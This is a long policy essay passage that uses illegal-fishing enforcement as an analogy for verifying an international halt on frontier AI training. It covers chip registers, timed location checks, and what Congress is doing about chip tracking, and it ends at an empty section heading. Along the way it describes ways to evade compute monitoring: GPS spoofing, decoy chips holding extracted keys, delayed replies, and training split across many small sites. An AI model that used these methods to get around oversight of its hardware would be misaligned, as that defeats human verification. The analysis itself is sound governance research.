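A Norwegian shipyard built the *Thunder* in 1969. It later fished illegally in the Southern Ocean for Patagonian toothfish, an expensive species that restaurants sell as Chilean sea bass. The commission that manages those waters blacklisted the ship in February 2006, but the ship kept fishing for another nine years.

INTERPOL (2013) traced some of the ship's changes of identity. In July 2012 it obtained Mongolian registration papers as the *Wuhan 4*. A month later, observers saw it in the Indian Ocean as the *Kuko*, and in October it was in a Singapore shipyard as the *Wuhan N 4*. In April 2013 it requested entry to a Malaysian port as the *Wuhan 4*, but when officials inspected it in Indonesia a few days later, it was the *Thunder* and flew the Nigerian flag. The crew used removable name plates, according to New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries (*New Zealand requests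 INTERPOL notice to identify illegal fishing vessel*).

These tricks delayed the authorities but didn't fool them for long. The ship's permanent number, 6905408, appears with its aliases in *Thunder*, its entry in a combined list of IUU vessels. Indonesian and Australian officers boarded it in April 2013, and INTERPOL alerted all its members that December. Malaysia detained it in 2014 under another name and released it after a $90,000 fine. INTERPOL thought the ship's owners might have earned over $60 million since the blacklisting.

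Pursuit finally stopped the *Thunder*. In December 2014 the campaign group Sea Shepherd found the vessel fishing illegally, and the group's ships followed it for more than three months. Nigeria struck the *Thunder* off its register on 18 March 2015, which left it with no nationality. It sank off São Tomé on 5 April, and according to the list entry, the captain is believed to have sunk it deliberately.

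A court in São Tomé convicted the captain and two engineers. INTERPOL supported investigations in at least 15 countries into the network that owned the ship, and believed the network was based in Spain. Part of the ownership field in the vessel's entry still reads "Sold Undisclosed Interest".

Officials knew this ship's identity for at least two years while it kept fishing, because identifying a vessel doesn't oblige anyone to seize it. A chip register could fail in the same way. A halt would need rules specifying who must act when an inspector finds a chip with a false owner or no owner, and how soon.

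### Permanent numbers, blacklists and trade warnings

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, assigns each ship a number that stays the same through every sale and change of flag. It opened the scheme to large fishing vessels in December 2013 and to many smaller ones in 2017, and several regional fisheries organisations now require it. Bengtsson and colleagues found that the 569 ships they studied had used 724 radio identities in six years, so counting radio identities would have overestimated the fleet by 27%. This is evidence that permanent numbers improve the count, but not that they reduce illegal fishing.

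Regional organisations also publish lists of vessels that have fished illegally, and members are supposed to refuse them licences and ports. A listing presumably raises an owner's costs, but a profitable ship can keep operating for years despite one, as the *Thunder* did. Part of the reason is that old ships are cheap. According to Le Billon and colleagues, toothfish operators in the late 1990s abandoned vessels that the authorities caught, then bought others. AI chips are a better target for seizure because they are expensive. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a cluster of 1,000 costs roughly $31 million.

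The European Union puts pressure on the flag State instead of the ship. Since 2010 it has been able to warn a country that fails to control its fleet, and if the country doesn't improve, the EU bans imports of fish caught by its vessels. South Korea tightened its law on distant-water fishing after a warning in 2013, and the EU withdrew the warning in 2015. The EU also warned Ghana in 2013 and lifted the warning in 2015, but issued another in 2021.

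It is harder to tell whether the warnings reduced illegal fishing. Le Billon and colleagues note that estimated unreported catch has fallen since the mid-1990s and that trade measures like these may have helped. But the decline began well before the EU scheme, and it could also mean that more operators now report illegal fish as legal. The warnings mostly fall on developing countries, while large companies are better at producing the documents that new rules require.

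### Indonesia's moratorium on foreign-built boats

Indonesia tried a blunter remedy. Foreign owners had registered boats there under local names, partly to collect fuel subsidies. In November 2014 the government stopped trying to work out who really owned each boat and imposed a six-month moratorium on all foreign-built vessels on its register. Where a boat was built is much harder to hide than who owns it, since an owner can use a front company. The government then extended the moratorium for another six months and let the vessels' annual permits lapse, which excluded 1,132 vessels.

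In *Rapid and lasting gains from solving illegal fishing*, Cabral, Mayorga and Clemence (2018) measured the effect with several kinds of data. The number of registered boats above 30 gross tonnes fell by 27%, from 4,286 to 3,114. The fleet's total tonnage fell further, by 40%, because the excluded boats were large. A register can't show how many boats are fishing, so the researchers also used satellites and tracking systems.

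Some fishing boats use bright lights to attract fish, and satellites can count them at night. Using counts from 1,366 nights between April 2012 and December 2015, and adjusting for the year and the rainy season, the researchers estimated that the moratorium cut the number of lit boats by 20%. Other versions of the calculation gave up to 50%. AIS data showed that fishing by foreign vessels fell by more than 90%, while VMS data from the Indonesian government showed domestic boats spending more time at sea. From all this evidence, the researchers estimated that total fishing effort fell by 25%, which they considered conservative.

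The 90% figure is uncertain because foreign crews that entered illegally after the ban had good reason to switch off their transponders. The night-light counts help because they include boats that don't broadcast, but they can't distinguish foreign boats from Indonesian ones. By mid-2015 the number of lit boats was rising again. Cabral and colleagues attribute this to domestic boats replacing foreign ones. The VMS data support this explanation, although some of the rise in VMS hours came from more boats installing the equipment.

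The sinking of seized boats and a ban on transferring fish at sea also contributed to this result. Still, the evidence for the moratorium is much stronger than the evidence for blacklists or trade warnings. It suggests that a register should rely on physical facts that paperwork can't alter. For a halt, that means applying the same rule to every chip above a given capability, whoever owns it.

The rule also caught foreign-built boats with honest Indonesian owners. Indonesia only had to get the boats out of its own waters, and distant-water fishing kept growing worldwide during the same years. But a chip that leaves one country's register is still a problem for a halt if it can run somewhere else.

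### Offshore data centres and rented chips

The nearest AI equivalent of a flag-of-convenience state is a country that stays out of the halt and welcomes data centres. A developer could set up a subsidiary there, buy chips in its name and have staff elsewhere direct the work. The host would collect taxes and investment, much as an open ship registry collects fees, and might not look closely at how the chips were used.

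Moving a data centre to another country takes longer than reflagging a ship. Building one takes months or years, and a small country that suddenly imports thousands of chips should attract attention. But a customer can rent chips in another country and start using them within minutes, without appearing on a register of owners.

Of the 569 refrigerated cargo ships, 178 had an operator different from the owner, usually a subsidiary. In AI this split is normal even among the largest developers. *AI Chip Owners*, an inventory by the independent research group Epoch AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it mostly from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI launched a separate inventory of users in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). A register for a halt would need to list the owner, location and main users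 of every large cluster.

American export controls show how rules about hardware can miss remote use. In 2025 they restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but generally did not treat renting time on a chip in a third country as an export. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but had not finalised it when the administration changed a year later. In May 2025 the department warned that a company may need a licence if it knows that a Chinese customer is training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. It passed a new version in January 2026, which then went to the Senate.

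Most proposals for a halt contain little about this. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would make computing providers check who their customers are, and only the MIRI draft would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

Inspectors can still monitor chips in a member country when a foreign customer rents them. The larger gap is probably developers from member countries renting chips in non-member countries, where the chips might go unmonitored. Members could address this by applying the ban to their own citizens and companies wherever the chips are. There is a precedent in fishing. In 2016, Spain fined people and companies linked to several foreign-flagged toothfish vessels more than €17 million.

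That leaves developers with no tie to any member. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest country caught up, likely in a couple of years. They expect the two countries to bring in nearly everyone else by offering security and access to AI infrastructure or, if that fails, by imposing sanctions. The outcome would depend heavily on whether holdouts could still buy chips.

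### What the chip inventory can bound

Epoch AI's inventory is the closest thing to a public register of AI chips, and it gives some idea of how well subtracting from production records would work. Koopmanschap and Barten take a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from it. The unit seems to be H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million of those had been sold by the end of 2025, with perhaps 16 million in operation. One of Google's newer chips counts as 2.3 H100s, so the number of physical chips is different.

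| Part of the stock | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners, some unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

The last two rows come to about 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this too, since smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and national laboratories hold some of it. They expect on the order of a million to remain unaccounted for, though that figure is their judgement rather than a count.

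If they are right, somebody could have assembled a cluster of at most roughly a million H100-equivalents from untraced chips, and a secret cluster of five million is very unlikely. The real maximum is probably far lower, because the missing chips are presumably spread among many owners. But a million H100s at 40% of peak could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 40 minutes and one of 10²⁷ in a month, so a cluster of that size could still carry out any run that the proposals would ban.

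The verifier would need much greater precision to rule out hidden runs by accounting alone. Completing a run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, or 0.4% of the stock, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80, or one chip in 250,000. No inventory based on company accounts will be nearly that precise.

Even for large buyers, outside estimates can differ by more chips than a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs. Epoch AI bases its estimates mainly on chip makers' revenue, average prices, analysts' reports and buyers' total spending. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100) that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that Meta had acquired 224,000. Although Meta may have changed its plans, the difference of 116,000 chips, for one buyer in one year, is more than enough for such a run.

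The ceiling also doesn't cover chips with a known owner, and a company on the list of traced owners could still keep an undeclared site. Epoch AI has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones. It doesn't track which country the rest are in, and it usually counts a chip as sold when the maker delivers it, which may be to a company that assembles servers rather than to the final user. Smugglers can also move chips after a legitimate sale.

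A treaty body should be able to do much better than outside researchers, because it could demand serial numbers from manufacturers and delivery records from everyone who handled the chips. It could start with just five companies, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the tracked capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. China's share would be more politically sensitive, since Chinese officials could presumably identify the owners but American inspectors would want to check their findings.

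The register would need constant updating, though. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so a register a year out of date would miss a large part of existing capacity.

### How small a cluster can go unregistered

No register is complete. Public registries of fishing vessels best cover those longer than 24 metres, which make up only about 64,000 of the world's roughly 3.5 million. Fisheries authorities can tolerate this gap because industrial fleets account for most of the illegal trade, around 85% by the estimate of Le Billon and colleagues.

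The MIRI draft waives registration for clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents. This keeps ordinary people and many small firms out of the system, and a single cluster of that size would take years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. But someone could split a forbidden run among many small sites that exchange results over the internet. The draft forbids this, since it treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. However, if inspectors found one of the small sites, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

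*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) reviews published experiments on distributed training and presents a simulator that estimates how well it would work at scales nobody has tried. The original threshold counted only computing speed. MIRI has now added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per site, the amount in 16 H100s. According to the simulator, this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

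More sites mean more chances of exposure. MIRI expects a secret operation on this scale to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. If each site independently had a one in 10,000 chance of being reported during the run, the chance of at least one report would be 63% with 10,000 sites and over 99% with 50,000. MIRI concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That seems reasonable for a model at the frontier, provided that a report about one site leads inspectors to the others.

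The argument is much weaker for a run just above the draft's limit. If we ignore the losses from slow connections, a month-long run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1,000 H100s, enough to fill only about 60 sites of the permitted size. At the same odds, the chance of a report is well under 1%. Whether this matters depends on how dangerous a model of that size would be. For now, it would be far behind the best existing models.

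Lowering the threshold to a single chip would close the gap in theory, but it would put universities and small companies under permanent inspection. A less burdensome option would be to keep the waiver for inspections but require sellers to record the serial number and buyer of every AI chip, however small the order. Front companies could still split their purchases, but an inspector who found one suspicious site would have a list of everything else its owner had bought.

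## Tracking declared capacity: transponders and chip location checks

A register records where each chip was on the day its owner declared it. The owner could later move 1,000 chips to a secret building, so the verifier has to keep confirming that registered chips are where they should be. Fisheries authorities have the same problem with boats, and their main answer has been to make each boat report its own position using an onboard device. The crew can switch the device off, or the device can report a false position or a false identity.

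### How vessels report their positions

An AIS transponder gets the vessel's position from GPS and broadcasts it with the vessel's speed, course and nine-digit identity number every few seconds while the vessel is moving. Nearby ships, coastal stations and satellites can pick up the signal. The messages carry no cryptographic signature, and whoever installs the transponder types in the identity number.

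A VMS unit also gets its position from GPS, but sends it by satellite to a government monitoring centre, usually every hour or two. The government approves the model, an installer seals it, and the crew can't legally switch it off or easily change the identity it reports. It is still as vulnerable as AIS to false GPS signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200.

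AIS is therefore the easier of the two to falsify, but outsiders are more likely to notice false data because many unrelated receivers can pick up each broadcast. VMS data normally go to the flag State, and other governments often have to rely on what it chooses to share. A halt would have the same weakness if each country tracked its own chips and sent its rivals a summary.

### Telling a switched-off transponder from a lost signal

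A vessel can disappear from AIS without anyone disabling its transponder, either because too many vessels are transmitting in one place or because the equipment on the vessel or at the receiver is poor (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*). Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, found a way to exclude most of these cases and produced the first global dataset of deliberate disabling.

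The researchers searched for gaps in 3.7 billion AIS messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. They ignored gaps within 50 nautical miles of the coast, where traffic is dense and tracking switches between shore stations and satellites. They also excluded areas where satellites typically received no more than ten positions per vessel per day, and gaps shorter than 12 hours, which can occur when few satellites are overhead. They classed a remaining gap as deliberate if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it began, because a transponder with such good reception that then disappears for half a day has probably been switched off.

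Welch and colleagues chose this rule by testing many versions on known cases from another satellite company. Of the gaps it flagged, 86% were deliberate, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the innocent ones. But it caught only about 47% of the deliberate gaps, an estimate derived from the 86% figure and a reported score that combines it with the share of deliberate gaps found. That balance is reasonable for researchers who want to avoid false accusations, but a verifier who has to rule out violations would want to catch more of them, even if that meant more false alarms.

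The rule flagged 55,368 events. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one, and the gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the fleet's time at sea, depending on whether gaps longer than two weeks count in full. If the real data resembled the test cases, the true number of deliberate gaps was nearer 100,000. Shorter gaps would add more. A boat travelling at 10 knots can cover 110 nautical miles in 11 hours, enough to cross a boundary, fish briefly and come back.

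| Fleet | Share of time at sea hidden by disabling |
|---|---|
| Spain | 6.5–13.8% |
| United States | 4.7–8.3% |
| Taiwan | 3.8–6.3% |
| China | 3.0–5.4% |
| All vessels | 3.2–6.0% |

The AIS gaps were clustered, with 16% of the hidden hours in waters next to Argentina's zone, 13% in the Northwest Pacific, 8% next to West African zones and 3% near Alaska. Welch and colleagues then compared the places where vessels went silent with the places where they fished normally. The best predictor of silence was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships loitering nearby, possibly to take on fish. Silence was also most common near the outer edge of national zones, and in or near zones claimed by two countries it was twice as common as the amount of fishing would predict. The fishing vessel *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times beside the Argentine zone before the coast guard caught it and charged it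 with fishing illegally inside the zone.

Some crews switch off their transponders for reasons other than hiding a crime. The Alaskan gaps came from American trawlers that the authorities were tracking by VMS, and the crews were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors. Tuna boats off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea seem to have been hiding from pirates. Another boat switched off its own transponder but left one running on its fishing gear, which showed the boat meeting a cargo ship and transferring its catch. Both vessels had permission for the transfer.

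The rule for chips can be stricter than the rule for ships. A data centre doesn't move out of satellite coverage or need to hide from pirates, so the parties could agree that prolonged silence triggers an inspection. If one chip in a thousand still missed a daily check because of a fault or maintenance, a register of 20 million chips would produce 20,000 missed replies a day. Most would be scattered, whereas moving a cluster takes hundreds or thousands of chips at one address offline together. Some military sites would probably refuse any connection to an outside server, and inspectors would have to visit those in person.

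### False positions and false identities

A false position is harder to notice than a missing one because the track looks complete. Analysts expose it using a measurement that the crew doesn't control, such as the receiver's location. A satellite 600 kilometres up can receive signals only from ships within about 2,700 kilometres of the point beneath it. In 2020 Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental group SkyTruth, used this limit to study ships whose AIS tracks appeared to circle near Point Reyes in California. The satellites that picked up their signals had been over other parts of the world, so the ships must have been there too, including one off Nigeria.

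The receiver check can show that a track is false, but it locates the ship only roughly. Satellite images can test an exact position. In 2021 Bergman reported false AIS tracks for about 100 European, Russian and American warships. In one case, AIS data showed the British aircraft carrier HMS *Queen Elizabeth* and its escorts at a spot where a satellite image showed empty sea. Radar allows the same check at night and through cloud, and researchers also use it to survey vessels that never broadcast.

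The warships' crews apparently did not create these tracks, so outsiders can also use false data to incriminate someone. During a halt between rivals, one government could fake evidence that the other had moved its chips, unless each location report carried a signature that only the real chip could produce.

Ships can also report false positions when nobody is trying to deceive an inspector. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, GPS interference disrupted the reported positions of roughly a thousand ships a day in and around the Persian Gulf, according to the tracking company Windward. The tanker *Front Eagle* appeared to be on land in Iran two days before it collided with another tanker off the United Arab Emirates. An enforcer who treated every impossible position as fraud would have wrongly accused hundreds of crews.

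The third kind of failure is a false identity. If two boats broadcast the same number, the combined track jumps between them faster than any ship can sail, so an analyst can separate them. If a boat uses the number of a scrapped or idle vessel, the track shows no such jumps. The IMO's numbers are permanent, but registration is still vulnerable to fraud. In 2021 the research group C4ADS described 11 ships involved in schemes to obtain new IMO numbers by passing off existing vessels as different ones. Detecting this requires someone to compare the hull with the paperwork.

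### Timing a chip's reply

A chip could report its position from GPS, as a ship does, but the signal is weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. IAPS instead recommends measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known location, which IAPS calls a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't replay an old answer.

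Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 12 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, the chip is at most 6 × 200 = 1,200 kilometres away, somewhere within a circle around the server. The true distance is shorter, because the 12 milliseconds include the time the chip spends signing. A second server in another city gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

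The method is hard to cheat because the owner can delay a reply but can't send it before the challenge arrives. Forwarding the challenge from a declared building to a chip hidden elsewhere doesn't help, since the detour adds time. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't show where the chip is, because internet traffic can take indirect routes. IAPS reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, about the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. By the formula, a chip with that response time could be anywhere on Earth.

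In two worked examples from IAPS, the one-way delay from a server in Osaka was 4.665 milliseconds to a data centre in Tokyo and 24.24 milliseconds to one in Shanghai.

| Actual location | Straight-line distance from Osaka | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at light speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | about 400 km | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | about 1,360 km | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

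A 933-kilometre circle around Osaka doesn't reach China, so the owner in Tokyo passes. The owner in Shanghai fails because the larger circle covers both countries. The last column allows for radio and laser links, which carry signals faster than 200 kilometres per millisecond, at close to the speed of light in a vacuum (300 kilometres per millisecond). At that speed, the Tokyo owner's circle grows just enough to include Shanghai, so an honest owner fails too. IAPS found that the stricter limit might wrongly fail more than half of chips. The simplest remedy is to put a server closer, in this case in Tokyo.

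Some methods are easier to fool because they use typical internet delays to estimate where the chip probably is, instead of calculating the furthest it could be. A private fibre line avoids the usual congestion and detours, so a distant chip seems nearer than it is. Delaying replies can also fool these methods. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays shifted the apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74% chance of escaping detection. In another, an attacker who controlled a third of the servers shifted it by about 700 kilometres.

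### From the right country to the right building

Location checks are easier for export controls than they would be for a halt, because American officials only need to know that a chip isn't in China. IAPS estimates that a few dozen servers could establish this worldwide, for less than a million dollars over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy globally. Under a halt, chips would be legal in both China and the United States, so the verifier would need to know that each one was in its declared building and hadn't moved to a secret site across town.

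Timing over the public internet isn't precise enough for that. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that size in northern Virginia would contain well over a hundred data centres.

The verifier could instead install its own server inside each declared building. In fibre, each kilometre adds 10 microseconds of round-trip delay, so the accuracy of the check would depend mainly on how consistent the chip's signing time is. If that time varied by a millisecond, the owner could hide a move of up to 100 kilometres. The parties would also have to protect the servers. IAPS warns that servers within reach of a hostile government are easier to take over, and under a halt the United States and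 China would each have servers in the other's buildings. Both countries could place a server in every building and compare the results, which would at least reveal tampering with one of the two.

Removing a rack of chips, driving it to another site and starting it up again takes days, so checking once a day would probably be enough to detect the move before the chips had done much work elsewhere.

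### If the owner extracts the key

Location checks work only if no other device can produce the chip's signature. Someone who extracted the secret key could move the chip elsewhere and leave a cheap decoy in the declared building to send the server prompt, correctly signed replies. This is like a boat broadcasting another vessel's number, but much harder to do.

Recovering a chip's key may not be hard enough to stop a government. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia doesn't design its security features to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand, and laboratory equipment might recover the key. Smugglers trying to sell chips at a profit will rarely attempt this, but a state that wants to hide a cluster has the laboratories and can keep the chips for as long as it likes.

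Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two chips leave the factory exactly alike. In their test, different parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its patterns for many random starting numbers. Later, a server would send the chip one of those numbers and check both the pattern and how long the reply takes.

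Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, with two starting numbers and ten runs of each. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. The results are encouraging, but 24 chips is a tiny sample for a register that would hold millions. They don't yet know whether the patterns survive transport, ageing or a change of temperature, or whether someone could simulate a chip well enough to imitate it.

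A more immediate problem is that each run of the test took about 2.9 seconds, which the server has to subtract to find the travel time. An owner who made the test run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometres. The fingerprint can therefore show which chip is answering but not yet where it is. A verifier could use both checks, with a quick signature for distance and an occasional fingerprint to expose decoys. But a cheat who had any warning of the fingerprint test might bring the real chip back for it. Inspectors with tamper-proof seals would be a sensible third check.

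### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Companies have begun tracking chips for a different reason, to stop them being smuggled into China. Nvidia's tool, Fleet Intelligence, began in 2025 as an optional service that helps data-centre operators monitor their chips. According to Nvidia's technical description, a small program on the owner's computers sends readings to an outside service, which also checks the chips' identity cryptographically. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location partly from signal delays.

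On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence then covered more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly half a percent of the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, though one figure counts chips and the other counts H100-equivalents. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to customers who refused. Voltgrid News also reports that the identity check works only on the two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which would leave out the H100s and H200s that a hidden cluster might well contain.

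The American government may soon require chip tracking by law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill would require advanced chips to have a security mechanism before export, and would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with them (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). The bill had not become law by early December 2026, but it was close. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for over half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. He had not signalled support before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

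The Act requires less than the phrase "location tracking" suggests. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft accepts facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals from the chip. Companies would choose the method, according to Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which approves of this, although the Commerce Department could demand more. An attestation is only the company's word, so if most exporters choose it, the law will work more like AIS than like a timed check.

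The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The feasibility objection now looks like the weakest one. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, but it is now requiring its customers to use a tracking tool. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers had already demonstrated the timing method on H100s.

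Nvidia also objected that chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an AI safety campaign group, replies that the Act forbids such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. Still, a timed reply needs no kill switch and gives the server little beyond the chip's identity and maximum distance from it.

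China has objected too. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Whether or not that is true, China's suspicion is understandable, because Fleet Intelligence sends detailed readings to an American company and exists partly to support audits by the American export-control agency. A halt would need a system that China helped to design, that it could examine, and that covered Chinese chips as well as American ones. China might accept a bare timing check more readily than Nvidia's software, because the check reveals much less about what a data centre is doing.

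Location tracking can't show what the chips are computing, but a verifier who knows that they are still in the declared building at least knows where to send inspectors. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* goes too far in dismissing tracking partly because of this limitation.

Fleet Intelligence collects some evidence of use, including power consumption and how busy each chip is. But these readings come through a program on the owner's computers, so an owner hiding a training run could alter them. To check workloads, a verifier would need measurements from equipment that the owner doesn't control, just as analysts needed satellite images to test the warships' reported positions.

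## Searching for undeclared capacity

An unregistered chip never sends a location reply, so a missing reply can't reveal it. Investigators have to look for signs that its owner can't easily hide, such as heat and power use, or for people who know about it. Fisheries researchers face a similar task when they survey fleets that don't appear in public tracking data, and in one case they checked their count against another.

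### The hidden fleet off North Korea

Several countries' fleets catch the same stock of Japanese flying squid in the waters between the Koreas, Japan and Russia. Reported catches in South Korean and Japanese waters fell by about 80% between 2003 and the late 2010s. In 2017, after North Korea tested ballistic missiles, the UN Security Council barred it from selling or transferring fishing rights. South Korea's coast guard still saw hundreds of vessels crossing into North Korean waters.

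In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2020) counted these vessels by combining four satellite technologies, each with a serious gap. AIS gives a vessel's identity and track, but few of these vessels used it. Radar detects large metal ships through cloud, but the radar satellites didn't cover the area regularly. The VIIRS sensor passes over every night and picks up bright lights, but not through cloud. Ordinary satellite photographs are the best way to tell what kind of vessel is present, but cloud blocks them too.

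Most of the foreign vessels were pair trawlers, which fish two at a time. The researchers obtained 22 days of photographs with a resolution of 3 metres, covering most of the waters that North Korea claims, and trained a neural network to recognise the pairs. They then pointed a sharper satellite camera at the places where the network had found the fleet, to confirm that the ships were trawlers. They also checked the fleet's size and position against radar images from three satellites. To find out where the ships came from, they matched 140 that did broadcast AIS to ships in the photographs, and followed the AIS tracks back to Chinese ports.

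The other foreign vessels were squid boats 55 to 60 metres long, which attract their catch with up to 700 bulbs. They are so much brighter than the region's other boats that VIIRS can identify them by brightness alone. On the night of 24 October 2017, radar detected the pair trawlers but missed North Korea's small wooden boats. Two hours later, VIIRS detected the wooden boats, which carry a few bulbs each, but missed the trawlers.

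Every survey missed some ships because of cloud and incomplete coverage, so the researchers used the highest count in each half-month as their estimate of how many were active. They found at least 904 vessels in 2017 (796 pair trawlers and 108 lighting vessels) and at least 718 in 2018 (588 and 130). They estimated that these vessels caught more than 164,000 tonnes of squid over the two years, about as much as Japan and South Korea caught together, and that the catch was worth over $440 million.

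The satellite estimate of days spent fishing was 70% of the number implied by the coast guard's count of vessels crossing the boundary in 2017, and 91% in 2018. This is close for a fleet that published almost nothing about itself, and the shortfall suggests that the satellite method missed ships rather than counting ships that weren't there.

The researchers could establish that the fishing was illegal without knowing whether either government had authorised it. If either had, that government was violating the sanctions, which China said it supported. If neither had, the vessels were fishing without permission. Similarly, an undeclared data centre would break the agreement whether or not the government knew about it.

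The fleet was still active in 2020. Global Fishing Watch's *New Technology Unveils Massive Illegal Fishing by Dark Fleets in North Korea* (2020) reported that early data from the squid season that began in May showed over 600 pair trawlers from China in North Korean waters.

### How much fishing public tracking misses

In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) studied radar images of coastal waters worldwide from 2017 to 2021. The images cover more than 15% of the ocean, where over three-quarters of industrial activity takes place. The researchers used neural networks to find ships and identify fishing vessels, then compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels didn't appear in public tracking data, nor did 21% to 30% of other vessels.

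The missing vessels distort estimates of where fishing happens as well as how much there is. AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia do similar amounts of fishing, but radar shows that 70% of fishing vessels are in Asia. A chip register would probably have the same bias towards countries that report fully.

Many of the untracked vessels were fishing legally, but known offenders rarely broadcast their positions. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* notes that only a handful of the few hundred vessels on the IUU list used AIS in 2020 and 2021.

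The global map also showed fishing that the North Korean survey had missed. Most of the undisclosed fishing around the Korean Peninsula was on the western side, whereas the squid fleet worked in the east. The western waters had the highest density of fishing vessels in the world from 2017 to 2019, about 40 per 1,000 square kilometres, and the number peaked each May while China's own waters were closed to fishing. Even a careful search of one area can't rule out a larger violation in a neighbouring area.

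Paolo and colleagues found untracked fishing vessels in protected areas too, on average more than five a week in the Galápagos Marine Reserve and more than 20 in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. Two July 2025 papers in *Science* on protected areas worldwide seem at first to contradict each other. Raynor and colleagues found very little industrial fishing, about one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres at any moment, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. Seguin and colleagues found industrial fishing vessels in nearly half of coastal protected areas and reported that public systems did not track about two-thirds of them.

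The findings differ mainly because Raynor and colleagues studied only areas that ban industrial fishing, while Seguin and colleagues included many that allow it. The two papers also use different measures. The average density of vessels can be very low even if a few vessels enter many reserves, whereas the share of reserves with any fishing rises with every reserve that a vessel enters. Average density matters more for fish stocks, but the verifier of a halt would need to know whether there was any violation.

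### What satellite images show of a data centre

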